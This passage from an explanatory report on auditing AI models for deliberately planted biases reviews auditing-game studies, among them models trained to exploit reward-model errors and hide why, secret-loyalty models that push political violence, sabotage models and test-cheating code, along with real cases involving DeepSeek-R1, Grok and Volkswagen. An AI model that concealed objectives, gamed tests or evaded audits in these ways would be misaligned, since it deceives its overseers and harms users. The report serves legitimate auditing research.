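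Their method took about seven and a half minutes for the panda data, compared with 42 minutes to train the model. An auditor with a day to spare could train a model of this size and observe the real effect. The time saved matters more for large models, or for a developer that has to screen hundreds of datasets. The developer can then train copies on the few that look suspicious.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes a way to look for traits without naming them in advance. The method breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a formal tone or a refusal. It then tests statistically whether each feature is more active in a dataset's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. The features that differ most form a list of things the data may reward, and a person can ask why, say, agreement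 with the user is on it.

They applied this to Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, and found signs that it would weaken a model's safeguards. After training on Dolci, the model did become easier to jailbreak, meaning that users could more easily trick it into ignoring its safety rules. It also flattered users more. Nobody has suggested that Dolci's makers intended either effect.

In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the training examples to plant traits such as overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. That was enough to change the model's behaviour, and several of their countermeasures greatly reduced the effect. But the researchers already knew which traits they had planted and had built a detector for each one from separate examples. The experiment shows that a developer can suppress a known bias during training, which is easier than finding one that somebody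 has hidden.

A feature can appear on the list only if the model already represents the concept and the researchers' tools can isolate it. A preference for one obscure company might not have its own feature and might instead show up as general enthusiasm for business, which a reviewer would probably not flag.

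## Experiments in which auditors searched for a planted objective

The most direct way to test whether auditors can detect a deliberately built-in bias is to train one into a model and have them look for it. Outsiders don't know whether a commercial model has such a bias, so an audit that finds nothing may have missed one. In these experiments, called auditing games, the people who trained the model know what they put into it and the auditors don't, so the organisers can mark each audit right or wrong.

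### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) described a game built around 52 invented mistakes that reward models might make. These included scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and scoring answers lower for advising people to see a doctor.

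A team at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that presented certain mistakes by reward models as real. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to conceal why it did so. The planted objective was to produce whatever reward models score highly, even when users would be worse off.

To check that the model had learned this general objective and not 47 separate habits, the team tested it on the other five mistakes, which it had read about but never practised. It exploited those too. A version trained without the made-up documents showed much less of this behaviour, which is good evidence that the documents caused it. Making this comparison requires the ability to retrain the model.

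Four teams of auditors then investigated the model. They knew it might behave in concerning ways but not what was wrong. They first explored freely. Then they had to explain the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other odd behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to the reward model's supposed mistakes and name more than 90% of them.

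| Team | Access | Route to the made-up documents | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | Odd answers, then internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but no feature tools | Trick questions, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | 14+ | 70+ |

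The feature tools, called sparse autoencoders, show the training passages where each of the model's internal features is most active. One researcher on Team 1 fed the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features it activated. One of those features led the researcher to the made-up documents. The researcher worked from New York and had finished before most of the team's members in California were awake, so the organisers put the others into a separate team.

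Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers, phrased as if the model were privately noting what not to mention. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study that existed only in the made-up documents. Team 4 named fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly. With the training data, the team could have ruled that out in many cases.

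Team 3 was allowed to use the model's parameters but never did, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and the teams differed in size and experience. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's own summary, calls data access crucial in this game but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

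### Searching 4.5 million records

The three winning teams received some 80,000 example conversations and 4.5 million sequences of general text, about 1 in 10,000 of which came from the made-up documents. By the $3/p$ rule, someone sampling the general text at random would have to read about 30,000 sequences for a 95% chance of finding one from the made-up documents, which would take 500 hours at a minute per sequence.

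After the game, Marks and colleagues tested how much a search could shorten the work of finding a made-up document by counting how many results a person would have to read to reach one. The work would be quick if one result in seven were made up, but one in 500 would be too few for the search to be practical.

Keyword searches for "AI model" or "concerning behavior" succeeded, although an auditor might not think to try them. Searches for the odd behaviours themselves usually failed. Semantic search, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning, did better. When the researchers used Team 1's sentence as the query, a made-up document ranked 20th. Descriptions of a behaviour, such as "recommending popular movies", often worked too, but examples of it usually didn't, because searching with a recipe for a chocolate omelette, for instance, returns other recipes.

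So Team 1 could have won with an easy search that didn't use the model. The feature tools have an advantage when the auditor has only an example of the model's behavior. When the model adds chocolate to a recipe, features related to reward models' mistakes are active, and the auditor can use them to find the documents.

All of these searches depend on text that states the secret in plain words. The lender's file contains no such text, because the evidence is 1,200 missing records. A keyword search would also find nothing in a dataset of innocent-looking selected rows, the kind SALVE was designed to explain.

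An auditor who also has the model from before the suspect training can compare the two versions to find search terms. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that the later model makes more probable. On a model with the same 52 planted beliefs, it found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of them. On Spanish text, it found names of colours, which matched a planted belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. An auditor who saw only the words would still have to work out what connects them.

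### A replication, and agents in place of people

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published the resulting model with its data. Two questioning techniques that had drawn the secret from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts got almost nothing from the new model after it had learned to conceal its objective. An automated questioner also failed, even when the researchers told it the secret.

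The researchers did find one internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a supposed mistake and when it processed the made-up documents. They used a tool built for the ordinary Llama model, without access to the planted data. But in ordinary Llama, the feature responds to chemistry and other technical text. They ran no blind game, so nobody knows whether an auditor who hadn't been told the answer would have noticed the feature.

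Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because a player who has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the original game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early idea, but when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

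Anthropic later reran the game in *natural language autoencoders*, using a tool that turns a model's activations into readable sentences. Agents with this tool could find the planted objective without seeing any training data. That weakens the case that data access is essential, but the tool has to read the model's activations, so it doesn't help an outside auditor with only black-box access.

None of these games tested whether auditors would wrongly accuse a normal model, since the only model they audited had a planted objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent first held thousands of test conversations with the models. The auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.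 He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

Without him, the agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the damning conversations individually, but there were too few of them to change the averages much. If ten conversations score 9 for suspicious behaviour and 2,000 others score 2, the average is 2.03. An auditor looking for a bias that affects few people should read the most extreme cases as well as the summary. These saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide.

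### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Four models were trained for each behaviour, making 56 in total. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. Within each half, some models received stronger training against confessing than others.

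An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that starts the model's answers | 51.6% |
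| Chat and a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

How the models had learned their behaviour affected the agent's success rate at least as much as the tools did. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on models that were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

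Auditors can get a model to repeat descriptions of its own behaviour if it was trained on them, but a model trained on examples may never have seen such descriptions. A biased hiring model would most likely learn from examples, such as selected past decisions, rather than from essays about whom to reject, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to engineered bias.

Running the agent several times would help with some models more than others, because its success rate varies widely. Ordinary chat exposed a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At the lower rate, five independent runs would succeed at least once 28% of the time, compared with 89% if every run had the average 35.5% chance. Five runs also produce 50 guesses, without identifying which one is right.

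In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a base model to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes all of them describe what they have learned. The add-on also works on models that acquired their behaviour in quite different ways, and in April 2026 it achieved the best results on AuditBench. An auditor needs the suspect model's parameters to attach the add-on.

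### Why good evidence can fail to help

Surprisingly, an agent could do worse with an extra source of evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often left useful tools unused. In two thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available without a helper, the agent never tried it.

Tools can also distract the agent. Petri's summaries helped it recognise models that give in to users who are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but its successes with the animal welfare models fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue suspicions taken from Petri. The honesty tool was worse, because it made models confess to faults they didn't have.

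Agents sometimes misinterpreted relevant clues. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passes the tests. The feature tool showed concepts related to programming competitions, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles. Petri's summaries of another model correctly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery. The tools helped when they pointed to a specific question. On the model biased against AI regulation, features about AI governance raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

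The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. A more capable model might make better use of the same tools, so these success rates are a poor guide to the limits of automated auditing.

### Knowing whom the model favours

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much auditors need to know before they start. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, when a user's views suggested that those acts would benefit a particular politician. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition. Otherwise they behaved almost exactly like ordinary assistants.

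The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, asking questions that auditors with different amounts of knowledge might ask. They checked every apparent success by hand. The table gives the best result that any kind of questioning achieved on any model.

| What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
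| The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

The 17% is 5 answers out of 30, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. Most combinations of model and question still had no successes. Strikingly, though, knowing the beneficiary helped even though knowing the trigger didn't.

An auditor who knows both can question the model to check a specific suspicion. In automated conversations that Petri ran with this information, the trained models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of cases, but the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor therefore needs a comparison to tell loyalty from general compliance. When the researchers asked the middle-sized model the same questions with four other politicians' names, the rate was 18% for the favoured politician and between 4% and 8% for the others.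 This works like a paired test in which the politician's name is changed instead of an applicant's.

Reading the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones in various proportions, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Share of planted conversations | Expected among 100 | Rated 5 | Of those, planted |
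|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Even in the last mixture, one of the three top-rated conversations was planted, so a reviewer who opened all three would have found it. But with counts this small, one in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 79%.

They also come from data in which planted conversations were common. The monitor gave its top rating to about 40% of the planted conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones over the three samples. If these rates held in a collection of a million conversations with only 1 in 10,000 planted, as in the Anthropic game, the monitor would flag about 40 planted conversations and 20,000 ordinary ones, so only about 1 in 500 flagged conversations would be planted. Encouragement of political violence is also easy to recognise as concerning. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler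 data might escape the monitor altogether, and the experts who tried to predict the effects of innocent-looking datasets barely beat chance.

An auditor who doesn't know what a model has been trained to favor may be able to make the preference more obvious. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for the soft drink Fanta in one copy of a small Llama model and a preference for owls in another. They then trained a small add-on to the original model to imitate an altered copy's word probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. Their explanation is that the add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it mainly copies the strongest consistent one and exaggerates it.

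They ran 30 sessions with each of two automated auditors, before and after this step:

| Planted preference | Petri, before | Petri, after | AuditBench agent, before | AuditBench agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta | 33% | 100% | 17% | 67% |
| Owls | 37% | 70% | 13% | 30% |

Larger add-ons also learned the preference but helped the auditors much less. Talaei and colleagues think their small one works well partly because it resembles the mechanism they used to plant the preference, so it may work less well on preferences planted in other ways. They also wrote new instructions for Petri on finding preferences, because its usual ones focus on harmful behaviour and might not lead an auditor to ask about soft drinks.

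### What a determined builder would do differently

The most unrealistic part of the Anthropic game was that the organisers handed over the incriminating documents. A builder with something to hide would leave them out, and the auditor would need proof tying the model to its full training data. Team 3 might have won without the documents, because its questions had already produced mentions of the invented Oxford study, and the model would list all 52 mistakes when asked about that study by name. But the approach that used the model's features relied on finding the documents in the data.

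The planted documents were also easier to spot than they needed to be, because they sat next to each other in the collection and reused the same fictional names. Team 3 first found one by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name from an example conversation. Marks and colleagues think this accident made little difference to the result, since the team was about to search for "reward model" anyway. Other clues would be harder for a builder to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes a small, recognisable part of a model. This may make all 56 of their models easier to audit than one whose behaviour came from its training data as a whole.

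In other ways, the games may be harder than real audits. Most of these models had learned to deny what they were doing, and a builder who never expected an audit might not train a model to do this. Real investigators may also have months to work, and can return with new questions after a complaint.

The effect of model size on detection is harder to judge. Lamerton and Roger's largest model had about 20 times as many parameters as their smallest, yet both learned the loyalty equally well, and no size was clearly easier to detect. This gives some reason to trust experiments on small models, but commercial systems can be far larger than any model in the study. The models also behaved less consistently in Petri's conversations than in Lamerton and Roger's own tests, though the two researchers think a well-funded builder could fix this.

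### From hidden objectives to hiring and credit

An auditor who suspects discrimination has an advantage that most of these auditors lacked. The law names the protected traits, which gives the auditor a short list of groups that a builder might have targeted. In Lamerton and Roger's terms, the auditor already has a good idea of the principal. The auditor also does not need to get a confession from the model, because its decisions can be compared.

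One AuditBench model treats people differently according to their employer, praising Anthropic researchers. The auditing agent rarely noticed this when it had only ordinary chat. When a helper had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and caught the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. If the agent had suspected from the start that employers mattered, a few paired tests might have been enough.

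Other parts of auditing the lender's model would be harder. A refused loan isn't strange enough to prompt an investigation, as chocolate in an omelette is, and a small engineered gap between groups could pass for one of those that ordinary models already show. A list of protected groups also doesn't reveal which proxy the model uses. Many credit models are not language models, and the lender's returns only a yes or a no, so auditors couldn't use the techniques that get a chatbot to reveal its training.

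None of *AuditBench*'s 14 behaviours concerns race, sex, hiring or credit. The planted controls in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit were closer to the subject but tested only the calculations. A game based on the lender would need three kinds of model, some trained on complete loan files, some on files doctored by removing loans to hurt group B, and some on files missing the same loans by accident. The organisers could give auditors different levels of access and mark them separately on finding the gap, tracing it to the missing loans and picking out the doctored files. Auditors with only the models and the files should do no better than chance on the last task.

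## Real cases and how they came to light

Investigators of real cases have no experiment organiser to tell them whether they were right, so they have to rely on records, admissions or repeated measurements, as they did at a London medical school in the 1980s.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had 2,500 applicants a year and rejected three quarters of them without an interview. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues made these decisions and wrote rules to imitate them. He hoped the program would save time and make the decisions more consistent. In 1979 both the program and the staff graded the applicants, and their grades agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all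 the initial screening.

The *British Medical Journal* described the result in an editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988). The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. The program then made women and ethnic minority applicants less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. According to IEEE Spectrum, an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average for being women. As many as 60 people a year may have lost an interview this way.

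Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this by chance in November 1986. According to his account in *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020), he walked past an open door and saw a junior administrator, William Evans, entering an application. Collier asked him to make the applicant a white man, and the score was 19, which was good enough for an interview. He then asked Evans to make the same applicant a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. IEEE Spectrum describes these as points taken off, but in Collier's account a high score was bad.

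This was a paired test, and one pair was enough because the program applied fixed rules, which left no noise to average out. Changing race and sex together didn't show how much each mattered, but Evans told Collier that race counted for much more than sex.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race discrimination law. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The program had been screening every applicant for four years when Collier made his discovery, and the case took about another 15 months to settle.

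Some people at the school had known for much of that time. Evans complained in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Collier quotes an internal memo that gives the reason as "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". A senior committee had also reviewed the program before the school adopted it. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that the school later said nobody had mentioned race at its reviews. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff did notice the rules about names and birthplaces, and that Franglen assured them the rules came from past admissions and would make little difference.

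Judged by its student numbers alone, the school would have appeared unbiased. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge explains that many minority candidates got in through clearing, the system that fills leftover places after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-white entrants and only 11% of its white ones. The bias affected interviews, so detecting it required data from that stage as well as final admissions.

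The evidence on whether the bias was deliberate is mixed. Someone wrote a penalty for race into the program's rules, and Franglen evidently knew about the bias, because when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied "It used to be worse". However, he seems to have been trying to copy his colleagues' decisions, and according to the *British Medical Journal*, the program merely reflected a bias that the staff already had. A builder today could get the same result by training a model on the staff's past decisions. Collier's test would still work on that model if its inputs included names, but the code would contain no 15-point penalty to find.

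### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard comparison for a product that behaves differently when tested. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year onwards, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

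Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW diesel in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation.

Even so, it took another 16 months to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted to using the software in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but finding out why took pressure from regulators who could stop sales.

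The researchers could also compare a physical quantity with a legal limit. No such limit exists for how many loans a lender should approve. An auditor can copy the method by comparing answers given during an audit with the decisions customers receive, but the difference will rarely be as large as 35 to one.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the customer in Tibet

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Anyone can download its parameters, so the security company CrowdStrike could test the model without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

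CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) used 50 programming tasks and varied only an irrelevant description of who the code was for. Analysts combined each task with 121 descriptions and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the code's security. A person checked 85 of its grades and found that it was right about whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

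With no description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43% that CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the description mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an earlier Tom's Hardware article on the same research, gives a figure of 42.1% for Islamic State, so the pattern isn't limited to groups that only the Chinese government dislikes.

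The model refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. Because there was no outside filter, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the model's parameters.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, that is about 48, and a two-proportion test gives a $z$ of about 2.1. With 120 descriptions compared with the baseline, about six would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance. The stronger evidence is that the bad results clustered around subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but CrowdStrike published few of the other rates, so outsiders can't check how strong that pattern is.

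*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to repeat the study. The researchers couldn't produce the effect even with much more provocative descriptions, such as a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology. But in one of their experiments, 85% of the code was vulnerable with no description. That experiment couldn't have shown the 43% increase CrowdStrike reported, because the result would exceed 100%. The researchers also had no background in security and lacked many details of the original design. CrowdStrike's finding is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

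An audit's results may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the other models, which were mostly Western, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive US topics, neither copy stood out. How a company runs or modifies the model can evidently change its political answers, but nobody has shown whether it also changes the code the model writes.

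Researchers have also looked for bias inside the models themselves. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internal features of models with different architectures, identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. To measure how the feature affects answers, the researchers wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. This method can reveal a bias that nobody thought to ask about, but it requires access to the model's parameters and doesn't show who wanted the feature there.

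CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the model wrote insecure code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained it to do so for particular groups. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may then have affected the code it wrote. If so, the insecure code was an accidental result of DeepSeek's deliberate political training, much as Anthropic's business-skills training accidentally produced a less honest model.

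### Curation that the law requires

A Chinese company does not need to hide that it filters training data for political content, because the government requires it. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and, as CrowdStrike notes, prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. A technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 applies these requirements to training data. Developers must check a sample from a source before collecting data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The standard lists violations of core socialist values as harmful content.

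This filtering is deliberate curation with a political purpose, but it isn't masking, since anyone can read the rule. However, outsiders can't see which sources a particular company rejected. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the same authorities that asked for the filtering.

The Interim Measures also require providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity or belief, including when they select training data. Producing less secure code for Uyghurs would therefore be hard to defend even under the rules that may have led to it.

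### What xAI told Grok's annotators

Researchers have measured how DeepSeek's model behaves, but can only guess what its makers wanted. There is a good deal of evidence about what people wanted from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, but much less about how the training data affected it.

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI employs "tutors" to train Grok by rating and correcting its answers. In a training document, xAI told them to watch for "woke ideology" and gave worked examples. One example asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. The sample answer was yes, but it added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document marked this as a violation of xAI's principles because the answer should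 have been "a hard yes".

These ratings are training data, so the document is in effect a labelling policy with a political direction. Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one called the project "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". But another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, found it "very normal work". The document also includes instructions to be unbiased and not to accept popular narratives uncritically. Otto Kässi, a researcher who has studied data annotation, saw the approach as a reaction to other companies' chatbots. A company can sincerely believe it is removing a bias while its critics think it is adding one, and readers can't tell from the instructions which of them is right. xAI did not respond to Business Insider.

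In a public post in June 2025, Musk wrote that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result (Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025)). He also asked the public for "divisive facts", by which he meant things that are politically incorrect but true. These posts show what he planned, but not whether xAI did it or whether any particular answer from Grok changed as a result.

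The best-known comparison of Grok's answers over time tested the effect of its standing instructions, not its training data. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters recreated earlier versions by giving the model the instructions xAI had used on different dates. One version declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. After Musk complained about Grok's answers on the subject and xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", a later version named the left.

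By July 11, 2025, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025)). A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Because the slant largely disappeared without the instructions, this is useful evidence that the training data didn't cause all of it. The comparison can't isolate any effect of the tutors' ratings. Measuring that would require training Grok with and without the ratings, which only xAI can do.

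xAI's explanations for Grok's worst episodes also concern instructions and code:

| 2025 | What Grok did | xAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the instructions without asking anyone |
| May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An employee got around the code review process |
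| July | Praised Hitler | A code update brought back an outdated instruction |

Users on X exposed the February change by finding the instruction, and a co-founder then confirmed it (Fortune, 2025). In May, xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how (*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*). In July, it blamed the instructions, not the underlying model (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*), and published the new instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

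Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check one way of steering the model, but it does not let them check the training data. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls the model "truth-seeking" and describes its initial training data as publicly available, produced by third parties or generated internally. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) is nearly as general about this data. Both cards report tests of flattery and honesty, but neither includes a test of political slant.

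According to the April card, when xAI's auditors used standing instructions to encourage misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model being better at following such instructions. As models get better at this, a company that wants a slanted chatbot has less need to alter the training data, so an auditor who finds a slant has more reason to check the instructions first.

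### Four routes to discovery

| Case | In use before exposure | How it came out | Time from exposure to proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's | 4 years | A member of staff saw the screen | 15 months |
| Volkswagen | About 6 years | Outsiders measured cars on the road | 16 months |
| DeepSeek-R1's code | 8 months | Outsiders tested a downloaded copy | Not proven |
| Grok's annotation | Unknown | Documents and workers reached a journalist | Intent partly documented, effect not proven |

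The eight months for DeepSeek run from the model's release to September 2025, when the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded the first public reports. Detection was probably quick because CrowdStrike could download the model and send it 30,250 requests without asking permission, which nobody can do with a bank's lending model.

Insiders can find out much more, but they suffer for it. Collier writes that colleagues ostracised him and told him he had lost any chance of becoming a professor, though he did become one several years later. Evans had the evidence on his screen for years and had already tried the proper channel. An audit that relies on staff coming forward therefore needs a body outside the company that they can go to, as Collier and Burke went to the commission.

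Of these routes, only leaked instructions start with what people intended. It is easy to read too much into them, because a policy for tutors doesn't show how much the finished model learned from it. Inspecting code works well when a person wrote the rule, as at St George's and Volkswagen. For a trained model, the nearest equivalents are the scripts that filtered or weighted the data, and nobody outside DeepSeek or xAI has published those.

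### No proven case in hiring or lending here

None of these is a proven case of someone deliberately biasing a commercial hiring or lending model through its training data. The St George's program comes closest, but it selected students, and Franglen wrote its rules by hand.

Even if no such case has become public, that would be weak evidence that none exists. Suppose each builder of a deliberately biased system had a 5% chance of exposure. With 20 such builders, the probability that none had been exposed would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. With 50, it would still be about 8%. But if the chance of exposure were 50%, at least one of even ten builders would almost certainly have been exposed. A lack of known cases would therefore be some evidence that few careless builders exist, but very little evidence about how many careful ones do.

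The chance of detection is probably low. A refused applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with. At St George's, the score was handwritten on the application form. Collier saw those forms at interviews and wrote four letters asking how the school selected students, but he got only one reply, which didn't address his concerns. A lender's model is less visible than those scores, and few employers publish audits of their hiring tools.

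A deliberate case could also already be on the public record as a disparate impact claim. A company can lose or settle such a claim because of its model's outcomes, without anyone establishing why the training file looked as it did. If the lender with the 1,200 missing loans settled one, the record would show a model that harmed group B, and anyone counting deliberate cases would leave it out.

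## Proving that the builder meant it

An auditor who has traced the lender's refusals to the 1,200 missing loans still can't tell whether the analyst who removed them was prejudiced or careless. Another lender could have an identical file without deleting anything, because its loan officers spent years turning away creditworthy applicants from group B, so few people in that group had loans to repay.

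That other lender's file would match its ledger, which would clear the lender of tampering, but its model would still contain the past prejudice.

### The argument over masking

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst treat masking as clearly illegal but hard to prove. An employer who hides prejudice behind a model is still discriminating intentionally. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, forbids that whatever tool the employer uses. Barocas and Selbst told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that such discrimination could be "difficult or impossible to detect", which is in tension with their view that masking is rare.

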